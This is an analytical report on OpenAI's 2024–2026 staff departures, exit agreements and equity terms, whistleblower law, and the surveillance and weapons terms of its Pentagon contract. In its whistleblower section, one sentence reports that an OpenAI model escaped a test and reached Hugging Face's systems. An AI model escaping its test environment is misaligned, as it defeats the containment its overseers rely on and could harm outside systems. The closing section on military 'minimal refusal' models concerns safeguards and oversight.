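Read generously, this is an account of people who disagreed about research and sensibly parted. A company that had decided to learn from deployment would naturally lose researchers who preferred to solve the theory first, even if nobody behaved badly. But this explanation differs from Brockman's. If the chief executive's approach puts off people with traditional views about AI safety, their exits result from how he runs the company, and comparing them with the turnover of salespeople overlooks that. The Decoder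 went too far in the other direction when it suggested that the vibes finally explained the "brain drain". Altman was describing himself, which does not establish why any particular researcher left.

Brockman's claim that the 2026 departures were not unusual also looks doubtful for senior executives. Palazzolo's chart showed more than 30 powerful people at OpenAI in July. If that group had about 40 members at the start of the year, losing a dozen by late August would be a 30 per cent loss in eight months. Hayden Field of The Verge said that people who study stock market listings consider changes at the top normal but found it unusual for so many executives to leave so quickly, since they know it looks bad.

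The explanations for individual exits sometimes conflict, though none involves a principle. Field suggested that some executives were probably cashing out. That could apply to Lightcap, but Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after about eight months and may have forfeited substantial pay, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). The article also reported that people blamed a "pressure cooker" culture. An anonymous source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders, while Brockman publicly thanked Dresser for leading the revenue team through "a formative period". If the source was right, some of these exits were closer to dismissals.

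### Heidecke, Achiam and Bakalar

The people who left in the summer of 2026 included Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, who had led OpenAI's work on its mission; Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Their jobs make their reasons for leaving more interesting.

Achiam told colleagues on 7 July that he would leave after nearly nine years. He said no single incident had prompted the decision and that he planned to keep working on safe AI outside a major lab, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a Wired report. He had joined as an intern and become a safety researcher. In September 2024 Altman put him in charge of a new mission alignment team, created to promote the company's stated mission. OpenAI disbanded the seven-person team in early 2026 and made Achiam chief futurist, as Platformer's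 *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported.

Achiam may have left because he had lost his team, or because he no longer thought a large AI company was the right place for safety work. But the phrase "no single incident" is equally consistent with objections that built up slowly and with no objections at all. He may simply have been ready to leave after nine years.

Heidecke told staff the same week that he was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and had run safety systems since 2024. Maxwell Zeff, who broke the news in Wired, reported that the exit followed a reorganisation that placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose job OpenAI expanded to cover research and safety. Heidecke gave no public reason, but Mark Chen, the chief research officer, thanked him and said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and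 launches.

Chen also told staff that OpenAI was training models at "a much faster cadence", with shorter release cycles, and that this had created bigger coordination problems for safety than ever before. Robinson said something similar about the pace of launches when he resigned three months later, though he and Chen disagreed about whether the company could manage it. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* sets out the objection that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Heidecke may have left because he agreed, or because another executive had taken charge of his area. Gizmodo joked that a head of safety at OpenAI is pretty much always leaving, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence for the less generous reading.

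Bakalar's case is the least informative. According to Axios, the Financial Times reported in August that she had left after less than a year. She gave no public reason. Someone who leaves an ethics job that quickly may have found that nobody listened, or that the job was a bad fit.

None of the three exits can count as a departure on principle on this evidence. Heidecke and Bakalar left silently, and Achiam described a plan for the future without complaining about the past. The exits also don't do much to help OpenAI show that its safety leaders leave for ordinary reasons, because none of the three gave such a reason.

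The case that turnover is ordinary is stronger in 2026 than it was in 2024. In 2024, safety researchers left quickly while most of the staff stayed. In 2026, the heads of marketing, revenue and data centres were also leaving, so the loss of three senior people in safety and ethics stands out less.

### What turnover data would settle the matter

To show that safety staff leave OpenAI at an unusual rate, a researcher would first need a list of everyone who worked on safety on a fixed date, made without knowing who later left. Kokotajlo reconstructed his group from memory after the exits, when it is easy to remember the people who left and forget those who stayed. The fixed date also prevents reorganisations from hiding losses. A count of the safety teams in July 2026 would miss Achiam, because OpenAI had given him another job five months earlier.

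The records would then have to give each person's leaving date and distinguish resignations from dismissals, and departures from moves to another OpenAI team. A safety researcher who moves to a new manager but does the same work is not a loss to safety. Safety work does lose a researcher who switches to advertising within OpenAI, but a count of resignations would not include that move.

The comparison group matters most. Sherwood's 6 per cent covers all staff, including people whom rivals compete much less fiercely to hire. Safety researchers should be compared with other OpenAI researchers of similar seniority and length of service over the same months. Length of service matters because, for example, people with four or more years at the company might leave more often, having already earned most of their first grant of shares.

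| Time at the company | Safety researchers who left | Other researchers who left |
|---|---|---|
| Four years or more | 8 of 20 (40%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Less than four years | 2 of 20 (10%) | 36 of 360 (10%) |
| Everyone | 10 of 40 (25%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |

Safety staff in this example appear almost twice as likely to leave as other staff, but only because a larger share of them have been there a long time. They are no more likely to leave than colleagues who have been there equally long. Real data could also mislead in the opposite direction. If safety staff were newer than average and left just as often as everyone else, the overall rates would hide the fact that they were more likely to leave than colleagues who had been there equally long.

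Judging turnover on a small team takes several years of figures. A team of 40 with average turnover of 15 per cent a year will lose ten or more people about one year in fifteen by chance alone. The same figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind would help show whether a problem is specific to OpenAI or common across the field. If safety researchers left all three companies at the same high rate, the likelier causes would be burnout, a strong job market or doubts about AI companies in general.

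Even a proven difference in departure rates would not show why people left. To learn that, someone would need the reasons they gave in confidence, ideally to an outside interviewer and with no equity at stake. OpenAI has the employment records and could let an independent researcher publish totals without naming anyone. Outsiders could make a rougher count by taking the names on OpenAI's safety papers from a given year and checking where those people work now.

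## What changed in departing employees' right to speak

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI and then criticised it risked losing equity worth millions of dollars. OpenAI withdrew the threat within a week of its becoming public, and former employees deserve much of the credit.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI's employees often get most of their expected pay as equity. According to Vox, the company's terms since 2019 had allowed it to cancel a departing employee's vested equity, meaning equity already earned under the schedule in their contract, unless they signed a "release of claims" within 60 days. Employees tend to assume that nobody can take back equity once it has vested.

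The papers OpenAI presented to departing employees went much further than the promise not to sue that a new recruit would probably expect from that phrase. In a passage that Willison quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that the agreement forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging it existed would break it. Those who signed could still lose their equity if they later broke the agreement.

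The secrecy made the ban on criticism more effective. Former employees could not explain why they were silent, and job applicants could not find out what they would face when they left.

OpenAI also pressed departing employees to sign quickly. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit papers expired after seven days, although the company's own terms allowed 60. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

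One former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he would be unable to sell it instead. Because OpenAI is private, its employees cannot sell their equity on a stock exchange and have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. Someone excluded from every tender offer would own equity worth millions on paper but have no way to sell it, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

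Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. OpenAI later said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, but he could not have known that when he refused.

A court might well have refused to enforce the agreement. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people equity they had already earned. The company could have answered that the equity had always been conditional on signing a release. But departing employees would have had to risk a fortune in equity to find out who was right, and most signed.

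### From the first report to the release

Piper published her first report on Friday 17 May 2024, the day Leike accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. Altman apologised on X the next day, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, even if people refused to sign. He wrote of the clause that threatened to do so, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He invited former employees who were worried about an old agreement to contact him.

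The claim that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but it is a weak defence, because a company never has to carry out its threat if nearly everyone signs.

Altman's claim that he did not know is harder to judge. On 22 May Piper reported in Vox that the clauses were in the incorporation documents of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, which Altman had signed on 10 April 2023. All three signatures on the signature page were his. The documents also gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to wipe out the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. Vox asked how such terms got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not directly answer.

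Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers, so Altman's signatures show that he could have known about the clauses, but not that he read them. They still make his ignorance harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, is in a weaker position. He had signed a separation letter that stated the condition in one plain sentence, yet he told staff that the team had caught the problem only about a month earlier. He accepted the blame for the delay.

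Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who now works for its competitor Anthropic, later made a court declaration supporting one side in a lawsuit. He said that Altman "had directly lied to employees about the extent of his knowledge and involvement", as reported by Fortune (2025). The published documents are consistent with this accusation but don't prove it.

On the day of the second report, Altman, Kwon and Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, answered questions about the agreements at the weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Lightcap had signed the secret agreement for the company. OpenAI told employees that day it was removing the non-disparagement clause from its standard papers and releasing former staff from it.

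The next day OpenAI told former staff that, whether or not they had signed, it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted the message. Andrew Carr, who had left in 2021, posted the memo on X with the comment "I guess that settles that", according to BW People's *OpenAI Ends Non-Disparagement Clause For Employees*.

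OpenAI removed most of the restriction on former employees' speech by releasing them from their non-disparagement clauses. It did not release people whose clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them. Senior people with lawyers, who tend to know the most, are probably the most likely to have negotiated such a clause.

### Who deserves the credit

The timing suggests that departing employees influenced the change. OpenAI announced the release about a month after Kokotajlo refused to sign and five days after the first article. Bloomberg also linked the release to the press and staff, reporting that employees had been raising concerns since Vox's article and that executives had to answer them in person. OpenAI did not say that any departing employee had changed its mind.

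The main rival explanation is that OpenAI was already fixing the problem. Altman and Kwon both said the company had been working on the papers for about a month. If so, future departing employees might have got better terms without any publicity. But that work would have begun in mid-April, about a month before the apology and around the time Kokotajlo left. His refusal may have alerted the company to the problem, although no public document shows this.

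The earlier fix also does not explain why OpenAI released people who had already signed. On 18 May Altman offered to help only those who came forward, which meant telling the chief executive that they wanted to be free to criticise the company. The general release came after the second article and the staff meeting.

Former employees deserve the most credit for the release, because OpenAI gave people these papers only when they left. There would have been no story if none of them had been willing to break the secrecy, and several gave Vox documents. Piper deserves credit for checking Altman's apology against those documents, which made a narrow fix look inadequate. OpenAI probably acted quickly because current employees were angry. They held equity on the same terms, and OpenAI still needed them, unlike the people who had left.

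Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers, together with leaks by other former employees, led the company to change them. He had quit over how OpenAI would handle AGI, but a quieter departure on the same grounds would have left the papers as they were. In Hirschman's terms, the former employees had to exit before they could use their voice on this subject, but the change came mostly from voice.

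### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Time, eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo and William Saunders signed by name.

The signatories argued that AI companies know much more than the public about how dangerous their systems are and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks in question were not yet illegal. The letter asked the companies to promise four things:

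- They would not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
- They would set up a process for raising concerns, verifiably anonymous, that reaches the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let current and former staff raise concerns in public as well, provided that trade secrets stay protected.
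- They would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had just granted most of the first demand. The fourth demand is the most contentious, because a company has good reason to fear that an employee will misjudge a risk and publish something that helps a competitor or a criminal. The signatories accepted that people should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one exists, but did not say who decides whether that process has failed. If a board listened carefully to an engineer's warning and rejected it, the two would probably disagree about whether the process had worked.

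OpenAI has gone some way towards the second demand. Its board had already announced an anonymous hotline in March 2024, and the company later published its Raising Concerns Policy, the internal rules for reporting problems. But the signatories wanted an independent route, and the company runs the hotline itself, so employees who distrust the leadership may not trust the hotline either.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* raises a fair question, because the letter describes no specific incident or dangerous system, and readers could not check whether the signatories' fears were justified. Their confidentiality agreements may explain the omission. OpenAI had lifted its ban on criticism, but former employees still had to keep the company's secrets, which could include the evidence for their criticism.

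### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI whistleblowers also went to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In a letter to its chair dated 1 July 2024, they asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees waive their right to government payments for useful tips. They also asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Board Stewardship's *OpenAI Whistleblowers Urge SEC Investigation into Restrictive NDAs*.

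This complaint differed from the one OpenAI had settled in May. A company may lawfully ask staff not to share its technical plans with the press, but it may not stop them from reporting suspected violations to the SEC. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's past agreements and review its efforts to comply since then, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

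Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has campaigned against such agreements for more than a decade, took up the case. In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how often employees had asked permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023. He asked for answers within two weeks. There is no public sign that the SEC has penalised OpenAI, though the agency often keeps its investigations confidential.

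### Whistleblower law

California was the first to legislate specifically for employees of AI companies. SB 53, its law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who report safety risks and requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. But as Sayidali and colleagues point out, it covers a safety warning only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

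That threshold excludes many serious warnings. In 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an employee who had seen this coming and told the authorities. SB 53 would probably not have protected the employee unless they expected harm on a much larger scale.

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under a similar standard for decades. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial tracker, a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and go to a federal court if the department did not act. The remedies would include reinstatement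 and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

Retaliation is often hard to prove even with a good law. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She denies this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

The link between the bill and the people who left OpenAI is unusually well documented. When 22 organisations endorsed the bill, Senator Grassley's office cited both the June 2024 letter from AI employees and Grassley's own letter to OpenAI. But so far the departing employees have influenced only a proposed law. The Senate version had made no recorded progress between its introduction and spring 2026, and wtfvote.us' page *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* showed the House version still in committee.

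Its supporters have since tried other routes. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill and extended them to contractors. Sayidali and colleagues think this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The same month, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) circulated a broader draft in the House, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which also included whistleblower protections.

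Congress could also weaken California's whistleblower protections. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules survived would depend on the wording. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

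Even the federal bill would do little for most of the people who have left OpenAI on principle. Leike complained about a broken promise of computing power, Hitzig about advertising, and Kalinowski about a hurried decision. None of these is clearly illegal, and each would be hard to present as a substantial and specific danger. People with such objections depend mainly on being free to criticise the company publicly, so the end of the non-disparagement clause probably matters more to them than any whistleblower law.

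### Control over who may sell

OpenAI kept some power over its former employees after the release of May 2024. The documents that Vox published gave the company absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer, and the release did not remove it. Asked about this at the time, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". That answer covered only price, and former employees could still face different limits on how much they sold.

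CNBC reported on 11 June 2024 that in at least two of OpenAI's first three tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity while current employees could sell up to $10 million, and that former employees usually had to wait months longer to sell. Within two weeks, OpenAI had promised that "all sellers (current and former service providers) will have the same sales limit", according to CNBC.

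The next sale, that December, was more generous but still unequal. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that OpenAI had loosened its rules after criticism that earlier offers penalised people who had joined competitors. Everyone could now sell up to $10 million, but if too many people wanted to sell, current employees had priority and former employees were guaranteed only $2 million. About $2 billion of stock was eligible and SoftBank, the buyer, had agreed to take $1.6 billion, so up to $400 million might go unsold, and former employees would have borne all of that shortfall.

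By August 2025, current and former employees with at least two years at the company could sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $500 billion, according to Fortune (2025). But Gwern notes that as of July 2025 OpenAI could still bar former staff from selling. There is no public case of the company using this power against a critic since the release. The power can still discourage criticism, because someone with most of their savings in OpenAI equity has to guess how the company will use it.

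A stock market listing would largely end this control, since former employees could sell their shares on the open market after any initial waiting period. They would still have a financial reason to stay quiet, because a scandal could lower the price of those shares.

### Were the 2026 leavers free to speak?

Kalinowski, Hitzig and Robinson all criticised OpenAI publicly as they left, with no public sign that the company threatened their equity. Robinson's claim that its culture was "broken" would clearly have breached the old agreement. The May 2024 change seems to have lasted for critics like these.

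They were probably still not free to say everything. Former employees normally owe a duty of confidentiality, which may be one reason Kalinowski did not describe who had discussed the Pentagon deal or what they said. It would also explain why Hitzig and Robinson argued mostly from public events. Outsiders therefore hear more opinions from former employees than they did before 2024, but not much more inside information.

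The silent exits of 2026 are also a little easier to interpret than earlier ones, because OpenAI's standard paperwork should no longer have stopped Heidecke or Bakalar from criticising the company. Either might have negotiated a separate agreement, or might have had nothing to complain about.

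## What changed in the Pentagon contract

OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms of its Pentagon contract on 2 March 2026, three days after reaching the deal and five days before Kalinowski resigned, so her resignation cannot have caused that change. In July the company published principles for all its national security work, after the kind of consultation she thought the original deal had lacked. She may have influenced that process, but OpenAI has not linked it to her resignation or anyone else's.

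### The additions of 2 March

OpenAI added two sentences to the contract. The first bars intentional use of its system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon states that it understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of those people, even with personal information it has bought.

Purchased information matters because data brokers sell records of people's phone locations, web browsing and spending. The first version of the contract named only "private information", and Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* pointed out that this would have left such records "up for grabs".

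| Subject | Published on 28 February | Added on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct ruled out | "Unconstrained monitoring" | Any intentional domestic surveillance |
| Information covered | "Private information" | Also personal or identifiable information bought from companies |
| Link to the law | "As consistent with" a list of laws and orders | "Consistent with applicable laws", three of which it names |
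| Intelligence agencies | No exclusion | The Pentagon "affirmed" that agencies such as the NSA will not use the service |

In a post that Townhall reproduced, Altman described the new language as coming "in addition to everything else", so the earlier clauses stayed in place. The new list of laws leaves out Executive Order 12333, which the first version named, but the omission probably changes nothing because the list begins with "including".

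The exclusion of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, may be the most important addition if it is binding. OpenAI published the exact wording of the two surveillance sentences but only a description of this exclusion. It wrote that serving such agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote of "a follow-on modification", which sounds easier to arrange.

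Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. He argued in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work such as the war against Iran. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, also said that a real restriction would appear in the contract, not in a tweet. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, told an X user that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place". The exclusion therefore describes the current arrangement, which OpenAI may later change.

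Neither new sentence mentions weapons, Kalinowski's other concern, and OpenAI left the published clauses on them as they were.

### "Intentionally" and "consistent with applicable laws"

A spy agency that collects foreigners' messages also collects messages from the Americans who write to them. The government calls this incidental collection, though the agency knows it will happen, and maintains that it is legal because the Americans were not the target. Critics therefore worried about the word "intentionally". A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that it was "the get out of jail free card right there".

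James Clapper's 2013 Senate testimony is a well-known precedent. A senator asked Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Under oath, Clapper said no, then added, "Not wittingly." Months later, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

Suppose an analyst looking for one foreign agent buys a month of phone location records for a whole city, including those of 500,000 Americans. The February clause might not have covered these records, because information that anyone can buy may not count as private. The March wording clearly covers them, but the Pentagon could still argue that it is deliberately tracking only the foreigner, so the model is allowed to process everyone's records. If the analyst then asks the model where a particular American went each Friday, the tracking looks deliberate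 and the new wording should forbid it.

The additions protect Americans better against searches that target them individually than against bulk analysis that includes them, which is a serious gap in a clause meant to prevent mass surveillance.

The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the contract bans domestic surveillance, as the law also requires, or that it bans only the surveillance the law already forbids, in which case it adds very little. The second sentence supports the first reading. The government often buys data legally, so a ban on using bought data to monitor Americans would be mostly pointless if it still allowed every lawful use. A court might find this argument persuasive, although the rest of the contract could support the second reading.

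The published text also does not define "surveillance." Carson, formerly the Army's top lawyer, doubted that the Pentagon would apply the term to a model that compiles dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases.

OpenAI's defence of the original deal depended on existing law being strict. Mulligan said the company had accepted "all lawful uses" but had required the Pentagon to define the laws that constrained it, according to Fortune (2026). When an X user asked whether the Pentagon could analyse commercially available data at scale, Mulligan replied that the Pentagon had "no legal authority to do this". The Intercept showed that this was wrong. A 2022 US intelligence report described the military's purchases of such data, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers had approved buying Americans' phone locations without a warrant. If Mulligan, the executive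 in charge of the partnership, overestimated what the law prohibits, then in February OpenAI had less protection than it thought, and the explicit mention of bought data was a real improvement.

### Why OpenAI went back to the Pentagon

Several kinds of pressure, including from employees, preceded the additions. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", staff at Google and OpenAI urged their leaders to "continue to refuse" Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 signatures on 27 February, the day of OpenAI's deal. By 10 March there were nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026).

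When the letter had just over 450 signatories, almost 400 of them worked at Google, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. That leaves perhaps 60 from OpenAI, a small fraction of its staff. The letter also failed in its main request, because OpenAI signed with the Pentagon anyway.

Still, OpenAI had reason to care what its staff thought. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had spent months considering whether employees would accept its 9 February agreement to offer ordinary ChatGPT on a less sensitive military platform. Staff were divided, and some wanted the military to have ChatGPT so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage. The long deliberation makes Kalinowski's complaint more plausible, since the classified deal raised harder questions and OpenAI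 admittedly rushed it.

Customers also put pressure on OpenAI. Besides deleting the app, people joined a boycott called QuitGPT and protested outside the company's offices in San Francisco and London. Scripps News wrote that the customer reaction "seemingly prompted" Altman's statement about new contract language. The timing fits that explanation, but Altman did not mention lost customers.

Legal critics probably had the most influence on the wording. They had warned that the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models on purchased data, and the second new sentence addresses that concern. OpenAI had insisted that the original contract already ruled this out. Its spokesperson, Kate Waters, said that the system could not analyse Americans' data "in a bulk, open-ended, or generalized way", according to a Verge article copied by TechYes. If OpenAI was right, the additions only clarified the contract,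 but the company evidently found that its assurances were not enough.

Axios's reporting and Altman's own explanation link the change to this criticism. Axios's sources said that OpenAI and the Pentagon reworked the deal after "widespread backlash", and that Altman approached Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to ask for the change. Altman explained that "there was so much focus on this" that OpenAI wanted to make the point especially clear, including about bought data. He first announced the change in a post to employees, so they were at least one of the audiences he was trying to satisfy. In the same post, he admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

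The main rival explanation is that OpenAI had wanted this protection from the start, and that the lawyers finished on Monday the work they had begun on Friday. In a memo before the deal, Altman wrote that the company would ask to exclude uses such as domestic surveillance and "autonomous offensive weapons", according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). At a staff meeting that same Friday, employees heard that the Pentagon was willing to put OpenAI's red lines in the contract, Fortune (2026) reported.

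This is true, but it does not explain why OpenAI first published weaker wording and defended it. The company probably wanted a limit on surveillance all along, and the backlash made it seek a stronger one. The Pentagon also had reasons to agree. It had just expelled Anthropic, and Axios reported that the OpenAI deal seemed to be "on thin ice" unless the two sides addressed the surveillance worry.

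No one can say precisely how much employees, customers and lawyers each contributed to the additions. Kalinowski's resignation did not contribute, although she may have objected internally before she left. Employees continued their campaign after the additions, and staff from OpenAI and Google later signed a court filing in a personal capacity to support Anthropic.

Altman acknowledged at an all-hands meeting on 3 March that OpenAI does not "get to make operational decisions" about the military's use of its technology, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, an ABC News report carried by The Pulse of NH.

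### The principles of 8 July

OpenAI published its National Security Principles four months after Kalinowski left. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), the company held listening sessions with staff, consulted employees from research, safety, policy and government partnerships, and hired David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process and give an independent judgment. This process would have answered much of Kalinowski's complaint had it happened in February.

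The best argument for crediting her is that OpenAI responded to her resignation that day by promising more discussion with employees, among others, and the listening sessions could be how it kept that promise. But OpenAI attributed the new approach to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats, and said it was publishing the principles as it expanded its work in cyber defence and biosecurity. It mentioned neither the open letter nor any resignation.

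These other causes look at least as powerful as Kalinowski's resignation. A company that signs agreements with a dozen governments needs a common policy whether or not anyone resigns, and the staff who signed the letter were still there to press for one. Her resignation meets the first part of the test of influence, but there is no documented link. At most, she may have helped to make the consultation with employees wider or quicker.

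OpenAI's principles are more precise in some respects than the February red lines. They define domestic surveillance to cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, including foreign students and tourists, whereas the March contract language protects only "U.S. persons and nationals". They also rule out using AI to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people and then disadvantage them, to retaliate against people for exercising their rights, or to fabricate evidence. They replace the vague ban on "high-stakes automated decisions" with examples, such as a system that decides by itself whether someone meets the legal standard for arrest.

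However, the principles are looser on weapons than the red line was. In February OpenAI ruled out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. In July it ruled out systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". It said appropriate judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action", but people must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and other limits.

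If a commander sent a group of drones to destroy tanks in a ten-kilometre square for two hours, and the drones chose which tanks to hit, the February red line would forbid OpenAI's models from directing them. The July principles might allow it after what OpenAI calls "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI says that its contractual restrictions still apply and are consistent with the principles. That could be true, since a contract can be stricter than a general policy, but the policy shows what the company might accept in its next contract.

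OpenAI's position is defensible because armies already use some defensive weapons that fire faster than a person can approve each shot, and a rule requiring approval every time would exclude them. The principles also require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice", which would rule out having a tired officer approve whatever the computer proposes. Kalinowski's words were "lethal autonomy without human authorization", and OpenAI can argue that the commander in the example gave authorisation. She might answer that approving a mission is different from approving each killing.

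Enforcement is weaker. OpenAI promises "a set process" for judging each opportunity, with decisions that build up like court precedents, but does not say who will make them. It will share the decisions internally, subject to legal and security obligations, so the public may never read them. It also accepts that its "visibility may appropriately be limited" in very sensitive settings, which is hard to reconcile with its assurance in February that it could check compliance itself.

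### Five million dollars for oversight bodies

On 18 August OpenAI launched an initiative to help the public bodies that supervise national security agencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) promised $5 million in training, technical support and OpenAI credits. The company will also test tools that let authorised reviewers examine how an AI system contributed to a government decision, including what the user asked, what the model answered and which other software it used.

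An inspector with a few staff cannot read a million conversations between analysts and a model, but another model might find the hundred that need attention. OpenAI also says that the tools should work with other companies' systems where feasible, and that the oversight bodies will control the evidence and findings.

OpenAI's original Pentagon contract, from July 2025, was worth up to $200 million over two years. The $5 million initiative equals 2.5 per cent of that maximum, and some of it will be credit for OpenAI's own products. Only authorised officials will see the findings, so better oversight would not necessarily tell the public more.

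OpenAI linked the initiative to its July principles, not to staff objections. It may have grown indirectly out of the dispute in February and March, when critics asked who would notice a breach on a classified network. But there is even less reason to credit Kalinowski with the initiative than with the principles, because it came later and OpenAI had an obvious separate reason for it, which was to build trust with governments that buy AI.

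### A model that rarely refuses

In September, documents that the government had released under the Freedom of Information Act raised a new question about the contract. They described "OpenAI Mission Models" that were "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines.

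A low refusal rate can have a legitimate purpose. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, it declined. A military planner would find that model useless for the task, even if every strike were lawful. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". OpenAI's separate filters could still block a request that the model would answer. If the model refused almost nothing, however, the red lines would depend entirely on those filters, the contract and the people monitoring its use.

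OpenAI denied ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document seemed to be an earlier draft: "We rejected that language, the department agreed to remove it." The Pentagon said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's response made the denial harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the released files was labelled a draft. A separate document showed that OpenAI and the government had agreed on 6 February to an expanded version with the same number as the disputed one, P00003. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the disputed document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full account and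 then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

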